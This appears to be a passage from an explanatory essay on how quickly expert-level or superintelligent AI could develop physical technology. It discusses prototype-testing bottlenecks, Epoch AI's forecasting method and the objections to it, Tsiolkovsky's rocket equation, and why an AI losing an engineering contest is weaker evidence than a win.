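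As a simpler example, suppose 1,000 expert-level AIs with 20 test rigs are trying to develop a pump seal that lasts 8,000 hours in sandy water. Each round of tests takes eleven months. If one candidate seal in 100 is good enough, a round of 20 has an 18% chance of including a good one (1 − 0.99²⁰), so the AIs would need five or six rounds on average, or about five years. They would need just over a year if they had 200 rigs, or if they still had 20 but were clever enough that one candidate in ten was good. Adding another million AIs would help only if they improved the candidates or built more rigs.

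This estimate leaves out anything the AIs learn between rounds, so five years is probably too long. But it shows that any disagreement would have to be about the share of good candidates and the number of rigs. A contest like the one above could measure the share of good candidates for current systems.

Epoch AI answers three objections to its method, one of which is that people have already done this. Economists have estimated how much AI might increase growth, but the size of the economy doesn't show whether anyone can build a particular machine. Others have worked out in detail how to engineer a future technology. Armstrong and Sandberg, for example, combined a probe design from the 1980s with a procedure for taking planets apart, and argued that within decades humanity could start a project to colonise the whole reachable universe. Such studies usually don't specify how many AIs are working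 or how fast they run. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* assumes that ordinary people run the factories and doesn't try to model superintelligence either, so it gives a baseline for how quickly an AI could obtain robots. It estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months.

Another objection is that the future is too uncertain. Epoch AI replies that such calculations have worked before. In 1903, 41 years before a rocket reached space, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky used an equation for the speed a rocket can gain:

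speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass).

Reaching orbit takes a speed change of about 9.4 kilometres a second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. Hydrogen burned with oxygen leaves the engine at about 4.4 kilometres a second, so the rocket must weigh about 8.5 times as much at launch as when it reaches orbit (e^(9.4/4.4) ≈ 8.5). Gunpowder exhaust moves at roughly 1 kilometre a second, so a gunpowder rocket would have to weigh about 12,000 times as much at launch. Tsiolkovsky could therefore tell that liquid fuels might work and gunpowder wouldn't. Arthur C. Clarke similarly described communications satellites about 19 years early.

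Epoch AI admits that it picked successful examples. The examples are also better evidence that an idea is possible than of how long it will take. You can't use Tsiolkovsky's equation to predict how many engines will explode before one works, and the third step needs that kind of estimate. The estimate will often be a guess, but other people can see it and dispute it.

The last objection is that nobody can model a superintelligence, which is why Epoch AI starts with AIs at the level of top human experts. But its calculation settles the question only if those AIs could build the technology quickly. If they would need 50 years, it doesn't show how long a much smarter AI would need.

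### What possible results would show

The table lists some results that may appear in the coming years. In a chip factory, yield means the share of chips that work.

| Observation | What it would support | How strongly |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator certifies an aircraft part whose design no person edited | AI can do a whole design in a well-understood field | Moderately, since there may be many unreported failures |
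| An AI beats teams with ordinary software in 12 of 15 varied projects | AI is better than such teams at small projects | Strongly |
| An AI alone also beats teams that have the same AI | Cotra's expectation that people will become "worse than useless" | Strongly for small projects |
| Teams with AI keep beating the same AI alone as models improve | Narayanan's "co-superintelligence" | Moderately, since a later model might change the result |
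| An AI brings a new chip factory to full yield with inexperienced staff | AI can acquire or replace unwritten skills | Strongly |
| An AI gets a new airliner engine certified in one year | Very fast physical progress is possible | Very strongly |
| For five years, better models need no fewer prototypes, despite good laboratories | Lee's view that real-world data is the main limit | Moderately |
| AI loses most contests against human teams in 2027 | A superintelligence would also lose | Very weakly |

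In the factory example, staff who had already brought several similar factories to full yield might be supplying the unwritten skill themselves, even while they seemed to be following instructions. The aircraft part would be a more convincing test if it carried heavy loads and replaced a part that people had spent years improving.

If better models needed as many prototypes as before, the result would be harder to interpret. Physical facts might limit everyone, or developers might have trained the models mainly on software. The researchers would have to look at why the prototypes failed. If most failed for reasons an expert could have foreseen, a better model could still need fewer prototypes.

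### Why losing proves less than winning

If a current AI beats good engineering teams in a fair contest, AI can be better at that kind of project, and a more capable AI with the same equipment should do at least as well. If it loses, a later AI may still win, just as chess programs lost to the best human players for decades before one beat the world champion in a match in 1997.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a superintelligence would beat human teams at engineering. They give today's AI a 10% chance of winning the contest if that is true, and a 2% chance, through luck, if it is false. If today's AI wins, they should raise their estimate to 83% (0.10 / (0.10 + 0.02)). If it loses, they should lower it only to 48% (0.90 / (0.90 + 0.98)), because they expected it to lose either way.

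We can learn much more from why an AI lost than from the loss itself. If it lost because it never asked about sand, a more intelligent AI could avoid that mistake. But suppose its first pump passed every test and it still finished no sooner than the human team, because both had to wait for the same endurance run. A more intelligent AI would have to wait too, unless it found a quicker test that the customer would trust.
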